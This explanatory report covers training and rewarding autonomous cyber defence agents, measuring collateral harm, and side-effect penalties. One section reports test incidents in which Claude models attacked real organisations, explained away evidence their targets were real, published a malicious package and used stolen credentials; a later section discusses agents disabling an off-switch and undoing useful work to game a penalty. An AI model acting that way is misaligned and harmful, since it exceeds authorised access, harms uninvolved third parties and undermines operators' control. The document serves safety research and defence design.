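# Reducing collateral harm from autonomous cyber defence agents

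## What is an autonomous cyber defence agent, and how is it trained?

An autonomous cyber defence agent is a program that watches a computer network and acts against intruders without waiting for a person to approve each action. It may cut a suspect machine off from the network, block traffic, or restore a machine to a clean state. Security software has long raised alarms automatically. In research on learning systems, *Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) found five times as many applications in detection as in response. Unlike an alarm, a response can hurt bystanders. If the agent takes down a server by mistake, the server's users lose access just as they would if an attacker had taken it down. Collateral harm is this kind of loss when it falls on systems or people that are neither attacking nor compromised.

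The case for removing the approval step is speed. Intruders can get from a first scan to stolen data in minutes (Du and Kiekintveld, *FOE-Dreamer*, 2026), and human analysts cannot keep up. In December 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency also called for faster containment of suspected threats, that is, cutting them off sooner (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, 2026).

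### What the agent observes and what it can do

Suppose that two nights before pay day, monitoring software reports a port scan (a sweep to find out which services a machine offers) of a payroll server, followed by a remote login. This could well be the start of an intrusion, but it could also be an administrator's health check that happens to run just before the nightly backup. Du and Kiekintveld built both sources of confusion into their test network, where a scripted health check produces a scan that looks exactly like reconnaissance and a backup job opens a session that overlaps the attacker's in the log.

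The defender gets a new reading every five seconds. For each machine, or host, the reading gives the number of new alerts, whether the host is up, whether a decoy is running on it, whether any trap has fired, and the times of suspected exploit attempts. It does not show whether an intruder controls the host or what the intruder did last, so the defender has to infer both from signals that ordinary users also produce.

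In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured how often false signals occur on a cyber range, a network of virtual machines built for security exercises. The range had 37 machines, including a payroll host that the simulated attacker was trying to reach. The system watched for a set of attack steps, each a technique applied to a particular asset. With no attacker present, the chance of a false alert for each attack step was 1.7% per reading. Adding simulated office workers raised it to 3.3%, which at one reading every 30 seconds is about eight false alerts per attack step in two hours.

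The agent can respond to an alert in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they disrupt the people using the server. Du and Kiekintveld describe isolation and rebooting. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) and *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders* (Castro, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) describe most of the other actions, in simulated networks.

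| Action | What it does | What the payroll staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | Leaves everything as it is | Nothing, unless the intruder is real |
| Monitor | Collects more information across the network | Nothing |
| Analyse | Examines one host in depth | Little or nothing |
| Place a decoy | Sets up a fake service or file to trap an intruder | Usually nothing |
| Remove | Ends the intruder's processes; fails if the intruder has full administrator control | Little, unless it ends a legitimate job |
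| Reboot | Clears whatever the intruder keeps only in memory | Open sessions drop |
| Restore | Returns the host to a clean state, whatever control the intruder has | The server is out of service for a time |
| Block traffic | Stops connections between the server and other parts of the network | Staff elsewhere on the network lose access |
| Isolate | Makes the host unreachable from other subnets and from users | Everyone loses access until somebody lifts it |

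The milder actions give the agent more information but take time. While it analyses the login, an intruder could copy salary records or move on to another machine. But if the login belongs to the backup job, isolating the server would stop the payroll run needlessly.

### The decision problem in symbols

Researchers usually model this problem as a partially observable Markov decision process. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, 2026), which draws on a workshop of 25 specialists, lists its parts as (*S*, *A*, *P*, *R*, *Ω*, *O*, *γ*).

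*S* is the set of states, a state being the full truth about the network, including whether an intruder is on the payroll server. *A* is the set of actions. *P*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the network moves to state *s′* when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. *Ω* is the set of observations and *O*(*o* | *s*, *a*) the probability of observing *o*: a scan alert is likely if there is an intruder, and also fairly likely if there is only a health check. *R* supplies the reward, a number that scores each step. A discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy, *π*, is the rule that picks an action, and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total of discounted rewards:

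*G*ₜ = *r*ₜ₊₁ + *γr*ₜ₊₂ + *γ*²*r*ₜ₊₃ + …

The reward *r* has to include everything that is meant to influence the agent's behaviour. If a payroll clerk cannot log in, the total reward does not change unless someone has assigned a penalty to the lockout.

In this form the attacker is part of the environment. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (Palmer, Parry and colleagues, 2024) also describes a version for several players, the partially observable Markov game, in which attacker and defender each have their own actions, observations and rewards. That version fits better when the attacker is learning too.

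### Two families of agent

Some automated defenders do not learn. *COHORT* (2026) lists scripted agents, which run fixed sequences of actions, and planning agents, which reason over a maintained model of the network, as well as two newer families.

One kind of agent consists of small neural networks trained by trial and error in a simulator. Lohn and colleagues counted 20,938 parameters (adjustable numbers) across all the networks of one competition-winning defender, compared with 8.2 million in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Such an agent responds almost instantly, but it has no knowledge beyond its training and gives no reasons for its actions. It may also work on only one computer network, because a standard neural network takes a fixed number of inputs and adding a machine changes that number. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (Dudman and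 Bull, 2025) addresses this last problem with a single trained agent that defended simulated network segments of different sizes and layouts.

The other family consists of large language models connected to security tools. Castro and colleagues turned each observation into text, told the model that it was a cybersecurity expert defending a network, and asked for one action with a reason. The model needed no training on that network and could explain its choices, but it was slow. A simulation took about 4,705 seconds with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model of the time, compared with 45 for the small trained policies. Until the prompt defined "remove", the model also interpreted it as disconnecting the host rather than deleting malicious processes. This kind of error matters for collateral harm because the agent then chooses between remedies based on a wrong estimate of how much each one disrupts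 users.

### Simulators and their three roles

Developers train these agents in simulators because learning by trial and error takes many attempts and involves mistakes that few organisations would risk on a live system such as payroll. *The Path To Autonomous Cyber Defense* (Oesch, Austria and colleagues, 2024) estimates that training takes thousands to millions of rounds, with the network reset to a known starting point after each.

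The best-known training environment is CybORG, from Australia's Defence Science and Technology Group. It underlies the CAGE challenges, a series of public competitions to build the best defender. In CAGE 2, the agent protects a small factory network and has 145 possible actions. The reward function deducts points for successful attacks and each time the agent restores a machine. CAGE 4 replaces the single defender with a team. Yawning Titan, supported by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, is simpler and more abstract, which makes it less realistic but allows faster experiments. Researchers can set its network layout, available actions and reward.

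These environments name their agents by colour, a convention taken from military exercises. The blue agent defends and the red agent attacks. In CAGE 2 the red agents follow scripts. B-line knows the layout and heads straight for the most important server, Meander explores one subnet at a time, and Sleep does nothing, which tests whether the defender can recognise that there is no threat. Green agents represent ordinary users. In CAGE 4 they work on their own machines, use shared services, and occasionally fall for a phishing message that lets the red agent in.

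Green agents simulate legitimate users, the only people in the simulation whom the defender can wrong. Hicks and colleagues warn that a blue agent trained without them may learn to defend well while badly disrupting normal traffic.

Simulators can also make the defender's task too easy. Oesch and colleagues found that the CAGE 2 version of CybORG showed the blue agent every action the red agent took by default. An agent trained that way gets little practice with alerts like the payroll one. Oesch and colleagues added imperfect detectors, which catch each kind of attack with a certain probability and can raise false alarms.

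### Three ways to train

Supervised learning fits a model to examples that people have already labelled. For the payroll alert, these might be old alerts labelled with an analyst's verdict, from which the model learns how often a night-time scan and login turn out to be an intrusion. If the records also show what the analyst did, the model can learn to do the same, which here means checking the backup schedule, examining the server and leaving it running. But the records don't show what would have happened if the analyst had isolated the server. Suitable records are also scarce. Miles, Farmer and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence*, report that nearly all the large, good datasets in cyber security concern detection, with very little on response and recovery.

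Reinforcement learning needs no labelled answers. The agent meets the payroll alert many times in a simulator, tries different actions, and shifts towards those that earn more reward. What it learns therefore depends on how the rewards and penalties are set. Hicks and colleagues give typical values: a penalty of 2 for a compromised host, a penalty of 1 for restoring one, and a bonus of 0.1 for leaving things alone. Suppose the penalty of 2 recurs at every step while an intruder holds the server, a restore works at once, and later rewards count in full. An agent that looks one step ahead then does better by restoring only if the chance of a real intrusion is above 55%. If it looks ten steps ahead, the threshold falls to 5.5%. An agent that had learned perfectly to maximise reward over ten steps would therefore take the payroll server down to restore it on an alert that is false nine times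 out of ten. It would do so just as readily on pay day, because these rewards are the same every day.

The conditions an agent trains in matter as much as the rewards and penalties it is given. Nyberg and colleagues trained two versions of the same agent, one on clean simulated alerts and the other on alerts with 1% false alarms and 1% missed detections mixed in. On the cyber range, the agent trained with errors waited 94% of the time and the other 85%. With office workers present and the attacker heading for the payroll host, its defensive actions incurred a penalty of 4,157 points, compared with 11,770 for the agent trained on clean alerts. However, the agent trained with errors let slightly more of the attack through.

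Adversarial training exposes the defender to opponents or inputs chosen to make it fail. In the simplest arrangement, red and blue agents learn together, each adapting to the other. A red agent might discover that the defender ignores logins during the backup window and start attacking then. The defender would have to find another sign of attack, perhaps what a session does after login. This helps against attackers who depart from a script, though each agent must now learn against an opponent that keeps changing. Whether it also reduces collateral harm depends on what the red agent is rewarded for. If the red agent is rewarded only for breaking in, training pushes the defender to treat backups as suspicious. Rewarding the red agent for tricking the defender into isolating the payroll server would instead discourage overreaction, because the defender would then lose by overreacting.

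### How far learned defenders are in real use

Small policies trained in simulators are still mostly confined to test networks. Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use in 2023, and Oesch and colleagues reported much the same a year later. The UK's military research programme has gone further than most. Miles and colleagues describe a trial on physical equipment, including sensors, laptops and a robot, in which the agent's responses to a real attack were comparable to a human defender's. Hicks and colleagues record some success in moving an agent from a simulator to a real system, though this took a great deal of engineering. *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps* (April 2025), by QinetiQ, a contractor on the programme, still describes deployment in operational military environments as future work.

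The newest experiments are more realistic but still artificial. Du and Kiekintveld's network runs real software on eight hosts, but its users and attackers are programs. Nyberg and colleagues ran 134 two-hour episodes and also had five people with experience of log analysis do the agent's job. Against an attacker that explored widely, with office workers active, the human operators lost an average of 2,875 points to attack and defence combined. The best learned agent lost 8,597, and a defender that did nothing lost 10,875. Against an attacker that went directly to the payroll host, the same agent lost twice as many points as doing nothing. Five people is a small sample, and the scoring penalised lost availability heavily, but the gap between the people and the agent is wide. The researchers call their approach "still far from being practical" for a real organisation, chiefly because false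 alerts trigger it so easily.

Companies are already selling autonomous defence agents while this research is still maturing. SecurityInfoWatch's *Blackpoint Cyber Launches AI SOC Agent for Autonomous Identity Threat Response* (2026) reports the general release, in July 2026, of an AI agent from the security company Blackpoint Cyber that contains threats to Microsoft 365 and Google accounts by itself. Its job is much narrower than that of the simulated defenders, since it deals with accounts and acts alone only when its confidence is high. That threshold is meant to stop it from acting alone on cases like the ambiguous alert on the payroll server. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency, expects AI agents to be a powerful help to defenders but warns of new security risks where organisations design, deploy or monitor them badly, according to GovTech Review's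 *ASD urges care in the adoption of agentic AI for cyber defence*.

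## What counts as collateral harm, and how can it be measured?

Collateral harm can fall on three groups of people, and some of their losses are much easier to count than others. For example, if a defence agent isolates the payroll server on a false alarm, the clerks notice first because they can't log in. The bank notices next, when the payment file it was expecting doesn't arrive, and employees who have never used the server notice on pay day.

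Users of the defended network lose access to machines, files or accounts. Their losses leave traces in the organisation's own logs and help-desk queue, and a simulator can represent these users with green agents. Owners of systems outside the network are harmed when a block, a redirection or a piece of the defender's code reaches computers that the defender's operator does not run, and the operator may never hear about it. People who depend on a service, such as patients or employees waiting for wages, may have no account on any of the machines involved, in which case no log records what they lost.

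A measure of collateral harm has to track the losses people suffer, whether or not the agent picked the right target. Counting wrongful containments is therefore not enough. The count would omit the late wages caused by correctly isolating a payroll server that an intruder controls, and it would include the mistaken isolation of an idle test machine, which may hurt nobody.

### Harm caused and harm not prevented

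People can also be hurt when a defence agent fails to act. In *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019) set out a design for agents that would protect military vehicles and aircraft for NATO. They accept that such an agent may "break" the friendly computer, disable important software or corrupt data. They argue that commanders must weigh that risk against the death or destruction the enemy would cause if the agent did not act. They also allow destructive actions only on the computer where the agent resides, which gives the owners of other computers some protection.

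The two kinds of harm are hard to separate because each depends on what the outcome is compared with. Suppose the payroll staff would have lost 100 hours of work to an intruder, and they lose 40 because the agent isolates the server. The agent has saved them 60 hours compared with doing nothing, but they are still 40 hours worse off than on an ordinary evening. If a milder remedy would have stopped the intruder with only 5 hours lost, then 35 of the 40 were avoidable. If the alert was false, the agent caused all 40.

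### Four events

Learned defenders have too short a record to provide many cases, so the best evidence of how defensive action can harm bystanders comes from actions taken by people and conventional software. No learned defender caused any of the four events below.

The Welchia worm, released in August 2003, was apparently a misguided attempt to help. It broke into Windows computers through the same flaw as Blaster, another worm then in circulation. It removed Blaster where it found it and tried to download Microsoft's patch (Bekker, 2003, *'White Hat' Worm Tries to Remove Blaster*). In effect it was an autonomous defender that nobody had authorised to enter the machines it repaired. It could cripple a large corporate network even where administrators had installed the patch against Blaster, because it also had another way in (InternetNews, *'Friendly' Welchia Worm Wreaking Havoc*).

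The US Navy's network is the clearest example of the harm. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that Welchia brought web services on 50,000 PCs almost to a standstill. Updated antivirus software had already kept Blaster out, and the Navy was still testing the patch because earlier patches had caused trouble. Welchia could therefore have helped, at most, by closing the flaw a few days before the Navy did.

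The Navy kept its network running. A month later the US State Department found Welchia on its unclassified system and cut the connection between Washington and its embassies. For nine hours consular staff abroad could not run background checks on visa applicants, according to Nextgov's *Worm hits State Dept* (2003). IT World Canada's *State Department visa system disrupted by virus* reports that a spokeswoman denied the worm had infected the database behind those checks. The applicants' delay therefore came from the quarantine, not from damage to the database. It is harder to say whether the quarantine was excessive. The Navy's experience suggests that leaving the connection open could also have slowed the checks badly, but the two networks were different and nobody tested this.

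No-IP provides dynamic DNS, a service that keeps a fixed web address pointing to a computer whose numerical internet address keeps changing. Criminals used it to run two botnets (networks of hijacked computers), while millions of other people used it for home servers and security cameras. On 30 June 2014, Microsoft obtained a court order giving it control of 23 of No-IP's domains. It planned to block requests for the criminals' addresses and let all others through. According to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Microsoft was targeting just over 18,000 addresses, but nearly 5 million legitimate ones stopped working.

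Microsoft had chosen its targets fairly well. The filter failed because its servers could not handle the traffic. In a note added to a post by Boscovich, a lawyer in its Digital Crimes Unit, Microsoft acknowledged outages caused by "a technical error". No-IP's *Details on Microsoft Takeover* (2014) says that Microsoft declared the next morning that the problem was fixed, when it was not, and that the last domain came back on 3 July.

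The measured harm depends on what is counted. Microsoft's list of targets had 22,000 addresses, according to No-IP, so the seizure cut off about 230 to 280 uninvolved addresses for each target. But many addresses were idle or shared an owner, and No-IP counted 1.8 million websites and devices that became unreachable. Neither count measures how losing a connection affected people. In comments under No-IP's post, one customer said he lost the cameras he used to check on his infirm mother, and another said he could not receive calls because his company's telephone exchange relied on the service.

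**The CrowdStrike update, 2024.** CrowdStrike's Falcon software runs deep inside Windows to detect intruders. On 19 July 2024 the company sent out new detection rules that made the software look for a 21st input when it had only 20. The software read past the end of its data and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that the tests had missed the mismatch because they accepted any value in the 21st field. A staged release would have exposed the fault on a few machines first, but the company had not used one for these rules. Falcon contains machine-learning models, but engineers wrote the faulty rules, which CrowdStrike describes as separate from its AI.

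About 8.5 million Windows devices crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, according to a Microsoft estimate in TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*. That was under 1% of all Windows devices, but it included machines in hospitals and airlines. Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, tried to measure the effect on hospitals without access to their internal systems. They used their existing system, which scanned hospitals' internet-facing services every few hours to look for ransomware attacks. They used each hospital's previous two weeks as a baseline, and recorded an outage when the number of responding addresses differed from it by at least two standard deviations. They also tested the interfaces through which hospitals share electronic records.

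Researchers detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals. Health record interfaces failed 128 times on 19 July, up from about six times a day in the weeks before. The researchers looked up what each of 1,098 disrupted services did. They judged that 239 directly concerned patients, including fetal monitoring and access to scans, and that 631 were either irrelevant to patients, such as donation pages and test systems, or impossible to identify.

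CrowdStrike called this "junk science". Its spokesperson told Becker's Hospital Review (*CrowdStrike crash disrupted digital services at 750+ US hospitals*) that the researchers had not checked whether the systems ran Windows or CrowdStrike's software, and had ignored an unrelated outage of Microsoft's Azure cloud around the same time. The objection has some force, because a comparison with the previous fortnight shows that something unusual happened on 19 July but not which failures were due to CrowdStrike and which to Azure. The study also had no data on whether any patient came to harm. It is still a useful model because, unlike a count of crashed machines, it distinguishes a fetal monitor from a donation page.

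**The National Security Agency outage, 2026.** In November 2026, the internal network of the US National Security Agency (NSA) was disrupted for three days. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, attributed the disruption to patches for PHP, a common programming language, after which some systems did not restart as expected (Matishak, 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). Several unnamed sources gave CBS News the same explanation (*National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*).

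Most of the known harm fell on the agency's own staff. Managers staggered arrivals because logging in put the most strain on the network, and for a time they closed the headquarters to most employees. According to a source cited in *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026), classified work continued unimpeded. It was not known whether people or AI had found the flaw that prompted the patches. No one outside the agency can say whether the patching was worth three days of disruption, because that depends on how soon an attacker would have used the flaw.

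In all four cases, a single decision took effect on many machines before anyone could see that it was going wrong. A learned defender can also cause widespread harm, even if it isolates only one host at a time, when a vendor installs the same policy on thousands of networks. A harmless pattern that triggers a mistaken isolation on one network can then do so on all of them.

### Learned agents in other people's systems

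The nearest record of collateral harm from learned agents comes from tests in which language models played the attacker. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real organisations. Their task was to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional company's network. A configuration error gave them internet access, although their prompts stated that they had none. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look.

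In one exercise, the fictional company shared its name with a real one, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of its data. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, expecting only the fictional company to install it. Fifteen real systems installed it within about an hour. One belonged to a security firm that scans new packages for malware, which the model had no information about when it published the package. The model then used credentials stolen from the firm to get further into the firm's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into a company's application, but stopped once it concluded that the company was real.

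Anthropic at first saw these cases as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models. It revised that view in September 2026, after finding that the models tended to explain away evidence that their targets were real and recklessly continued the task. When researchers replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 case with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

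These figures don't predict how often a defender would harm outsiders, because Anthropic had told the models to attack something and had switched off the safeguards that come with its released products. The incidents are more informative about detection. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by the end of July had noticed nothing. Anthropic's own first search, through about 141,000 test runs, missed a fourth incident, which dated from January 2026 and became known only in August. A company that relied on complaints to measure harm to outsiders would have counted none of these incidents.

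### Penalising the distance from a baseline

The restore penalty in CAGE 2 covers a harm that its designers thought of in advance. Researchers in AI safety have looked for a more general penalty that would discourage side effects nobody had listed. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the agent this reward at each step:

*r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ) − *β* · *d*(*s*ₜ₊₁; *s′*ₜ₊₁)

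Here *r* is the ordinary reward for the task, *s*ₜ₊₁ is the state that results from the agent's action, and *s′*ₜ₊₁ is the baseline, a state chosen for comparison. The function *d* measures how far apart the two states are, and the weight *β* sets how heavily that distance is penalised. With a suitable weight, the agent will still cause a disruption that the task requires, because the reward for the task outweighs the penalty, but it will avoid one that merely saves it a little time.

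Krakovna and colleagues measure distance by lost options. They define the reachability of state *y* from state *x* as

reach(*x*; *y*) = max over policies of the expected value of *γ*ᵣᴺ

where *N* is the number of steps the agent needs to get from *x* to *y*, and *γ*ᵣ is a discount factor of at most 1. A state the agent is already in has reachability 1, and a state it can never get back to has reachability 0. Relative reachability is then the average loss of reachability compared with the baseline:

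*d*(*s*ₜ; *s′*ₜ) = (1/|*S*|) Σₛ max(reach(*s′*ₜ; *s*) − reach(*s*ₜ; *s*), 0)

Suppose the payroll server can be working, isolated or wiped with no backup, and that the agent can isolate, reconnect or wipe it in one step. Let *γ*ᵣ be 0.9 and the baseline be a working server. After isolation, the working state is one step away, so its reachability falls from 1 to 0.9 and the penalty is 0.1/3, or about 0.03. After wiping, the agent can never get back to the working or isolated state, so the penalty is (1 + 0.9)/3, or about 0.63, which is 19 times as large.

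This ranking is sensible, but a measure of lost options gives too low a score to harm that the agent can reverse. The outages at the State Department, No-IP and the NSA were all temporary, so they would score low. With *γ*ᵣ at 1, isolating the payroll server on pay day would score zero. The CrowdStrike crash would score higher, because technicians had to repair the computers by hand and an agent could not have reversed it remotely. The formula also gives every state the same weight in the average, so it does not distinguish a fetal monitor from a donation page.

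Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace states with goals. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions alongside its real task. For each auxiliary goal *i*, *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most reward the agent could collect for that goal after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

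penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

Turner and colleagues divide this by a scale, the sum of the values *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅), and subtract the result from the task reward with a weight *λ*:

*R*ᴀᴜᴘ(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) − *λ* · penalty(*s*, *a*) / scale(*s*)

The auxiliary goals need not relate to what people care about. Turner and colleagues drew them at random, and five were enough to prevent side effects in one of their tests. Their explanation is that the ability to achieve one goal tends to go with the ability to achieve others, so an agent that stays able to achieve arbitrary goals usually stays able to achieve the right one too.

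The absolute value bars around the difference make any change count, including an improvement, which matters a great deal for a cyber defender. Suppose the auxiliary goals are to keep a payroll server and a file server available, and each is worth 10 if the agent waits. Isolating a healthy payroll server lowers its value to 6, so the penalty is 4/20, or 0.2, times *λ*. Now suppose an intruder has crippled the payroll server, so its value is 2 if the agent waits and 8 if the agent restores it. The penalty for restoring it is 6/12, or 0.5, times *λ*. With these invented but reasonable numbers, the penalty for a useful repair is more than twice the penalty for a needless isolation.

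Turner and colleagues penalised improvements as well as losses because an agent about to be switched off could otherwise disable its off-switch without penalty, since staying on improves its ability to achieve almost any goal. Relative reachability counts only losses, so it doesn't penalise repairs, but it offers less protection against an agent disabling its off-switch. Both concerns matter for a cyber defender, because its designers want it to repair servers freely and to let an operator shut it down.

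The early experiments used small grid worlds, in which an agent had to reach a goal without, for example, pushing a box into a corner or bumping into a person. Krakovna and colleagues found that, with a suitable baseline, agents using either relative reachability or attainable utility avoided the bad behaviour being tested. Turner and colleagues found that the weight *λ* had to be chosen carefully, because their agent never reached the goal once *λ* exceeded 1.

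In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020), Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli applied the method to SafeLife, a larger game world based on Conway's Game of Life, in which patterns of cells grow and die by fixed rules. They report that a penalty based on a single random goal let the agent complete its task while avoiding many side effects. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), Krakovna and colleagues reward an agent for staying able to do other tasks later, excluding any task that would have become impossible anyway under a default policy such as doing nothing.

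This literature uses computer security as an illustration. Krakovna and colleagues remark that an agent told to eliminate a virus should avoid deleting files unnecessarily, but their experiments use grid worlds containing objects such as vases and boxes. In a grid world, the agent is usually the main source of change, and nobody is trying to make things worse. Neither condition holds in a network under attack, so choosing a baseline is much harder there.

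### The baseline while an attack is under way

An example network has ten servers, A to J, all working at noon. An intruder has a foothold on A. If nobody acts, the intruder will disable A at 1 pm, B at 2 pm, C at 3 pm and D at 4 pm, and then stop. The defender can isolate A and B at noon, which ends the attack and leaves the other eight servers running. The distance from the baseline is the number of servers whose availability differs from it, and *β* is 1.

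Krakovna and colleagues describe three baselines. The starting state is the network as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the network as it would now be if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, is reset at each step to the network as it would be if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The designer can compare this baseline with the actual network immediately or project both into the future first.

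| Baseline | Servers working in the baseline | Penalty for waiting | Penalty for isolating A and B, if any difference counts | Penalty for isolating A and B, if only losses count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state, checked at 4 pm | All ten | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Inaction, checked at 4 pm | E to J | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Stepwise inaction, checked a minute after noon | All ten | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Stepwise inaction, projected to 4 pm | E to J | 0 | 2 | 0 |

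The starting state seems a natural baseline for a defender because it is the only one that penalises waiting more than acting, but it also counts changes that have nothing to do with the attack. If administrators retire three old servers at 2 pm, the distance from the baseline grows by three, and the agent can prevent that only by obstructing the administrators. Krakovna and colleagues demonstrated the same problem with an agent that took a dish off a sushi restaurant's conveyor belt so that a customer could not eat it. If the operator switches the defender on after a break-in, the starting state also includes the intruder, so removing the intruder counts as a departure from the baseline.

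Under the inaction baseline, the retired servers add nothing to the penalty, because they would have been retired anyway. But if any difference from the baseline counts as harm, the measure rewards passivity. Isolating A and B incurs a two-point penalty because C and D are working when they would otherwise have been down. If the task reward is one point for each server saved, the agent gains two points and, at a penalty weight of 1, loses two. At any higher weight, it does better to let the attack run.

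The same baseline can also reward an agent for undoing its own good work. After the agent collects its reward for saving C and D, it keeps incurring a penalty for as long as they stay up, and it can end the penalty by shutting them down. In experiments by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent took a vase off a conveyor belt to earn a reward, then put it back to be smashed, as would have happened without the agent.

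Stepwise inaction removes that incentive because it penalises the agent only once for each action. If the comparison is immediate, though, it penalises the agent for taking A and B offline but gives no credit for protecting C and D, which the intruder would have reached only hours later, so waiting again appears to carry no penalty. Stepwise inaction can also leave a mistake in place. Once the agent has isolated B, that isolation becomes part of the new baseline and adds no further penalty. If any difference from the baseline counts, reconnecting B adds another penalty point, so an agent that finds it has isolated an uncompromised server scores best by leaving it isolated.

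Projecting both courses of events to 4 pm and counting only losses gives the most reasonable result in the table. Isolating A and B counts as no harm, since both would have been down by then. But the result depends on the time chosen for the comparison. By 4 pm, isolating the two servers has caused 8 server-hours of downtime, while waiting would have caused 6. The totals are equal at 5 pm, and after that isolation causes less downtime. Turner and colleagues compare the two futures at a single later moment, which is simple to compute but misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues use a discounted sum over all later steps, which avoids choosing a moment but still requires choosing a discount.

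The projection also depends on whether there is an intruder. If the alert is false, all ten servers would have stayed up, and isolating A and B incurs a two-point penalty. When the chance of a real attack is *p*, the expected penalty is therefore 2(1 − *p*), which is 1.8 points if that chance is 10% and 0.2 points if it is 90%. This is close to the measure of collateral harm we would want, but calculating it requires forecasting what the intruder would have done.

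In a simulator, the designers can obtain that forecast directly by copying the network at noon, running one copy with the defender's action and one without, and counting who lost service in each. The result is only as accurate as the simulated attacker and users. On a live network, the operator can observe only one version of the afternoon and has to estimate the other from similar days or networks, as Tully and colleagues did for the hospitals.

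## Does penalising disruption in the reward teach restraint?

Designers of training simulators usually put a fixed penalty on disruptive actions rather than trying to forecast what an intruder would have done if the defender had held back. The agent must then weigh this penalty against the damage the intruder causes. The best-studied example is the reward in CAGE 2, a public competition to defend a small factory network.

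### The CAGE 2 reward, term by term

Kiely and colleagues, who ran the competition, give the defender's reward at each step as

*R* = −0.1(*h* − 1) − *s* − *b* − 10*m*

Here *h* and *s* are the numbers of ordinary hosts and servers on which the attacker has full administrator control. *b* is 1 if the defender restores a machine in that step and 0 otherwise. *m* is 1 if the attacker disrupts the operational server, which keeps the factory running. The formula subtracts 1 from *h* because the attacker starts every episode on a user's machine and the defender cannot remove it from there. A perfect score is 0.

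Only *b* concerns bystanders. *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents* (Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks, 2023) explains it as a penalty for disrupting legitimate users, and it applies to any host. The paper also found that training is sensitive to both the absolute and relative sizes of the penalties, so the choice of one point rather than five matters.

Suppose one of the factory's servers runs the payroll, and follow ten steps of an attack.

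| Steps | What happens | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The attacker scans the network and breaks into a clerk's computer with ordinary user rights | 0 |
| 4–7 | The attacker has administrator control of that computer and works towards the payroll server | 0.1 a step, 0.4 in all |
| 8 | The attacker gains administrator control of the payroll server | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
| 9 | The defender restores the payroll server, which works at once | 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 |
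| 10 | The attacker still holds the clerk's computer | 0.1 |

Restoring the server was clearly right. The defender loses 2.7 points, but it would have lost 3.7 if it had left the server alone. The gap would then have grown by a point with every further step, or by more than ten once the attacker reached the operational server and began to disrupt it.

The penalty for the restore would have been one point whether it happened on pay day with 200 people logged on or at three in the morning with nobody there. It would also have been one point for restoring the clerk's computer, which one person uses, or for restoring a healthy server after a false alarm.

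The other terms do vary with the machine. Suppose 50 steps remain, and ignore discounting and the chance that the attacker spreads. The agent loses 50 points if it leaves an intruder on a server, so a restore, which loses one point, is justified whenever the chance of a real intrusion is above 2%. It loses only 5 points if it leaves an intruder on a user's machine, so the threshold there is 20%. An agent that maximises this reward should therefore be ten times as ready to interrupt a shared server as to interrupt one person's computer. There are good security reasons to protect servers first, but the reward has no offsetting penalty for the number of people using the server at the time.

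CAGE 4, the later version with a team of defenders, keeps the flat one-point penalty, according to an audit of that benchmark, *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026).

The original CAGE 2 code also had a fault. In *CybORG++*, Emerson, Bates and colleagues (2024) report that only some kinds of break-in reliably triggered the penalty for a compromised host. When the penalty was missing, a justified restore would have lost the agent a point with no apparent benefit. They released a corrected version and a much faster reimplementation, MiniCAGE.

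Agents trained on this reward do show restraint in one simple setting. Kiely and colleagues ran the submitted defenders against Sleep, an attacker that does nothing, and almost all of them scored exactly 0, which means that they never restored a machine. The penalty should produce this result, since restoring a machine on a quiet network can only lose points. But the test was easy because the simulator by default showed the defender everything the attacker did, so a defender that saw no activity could reliably conclude that nothing was wrong.

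### Five rewards compared

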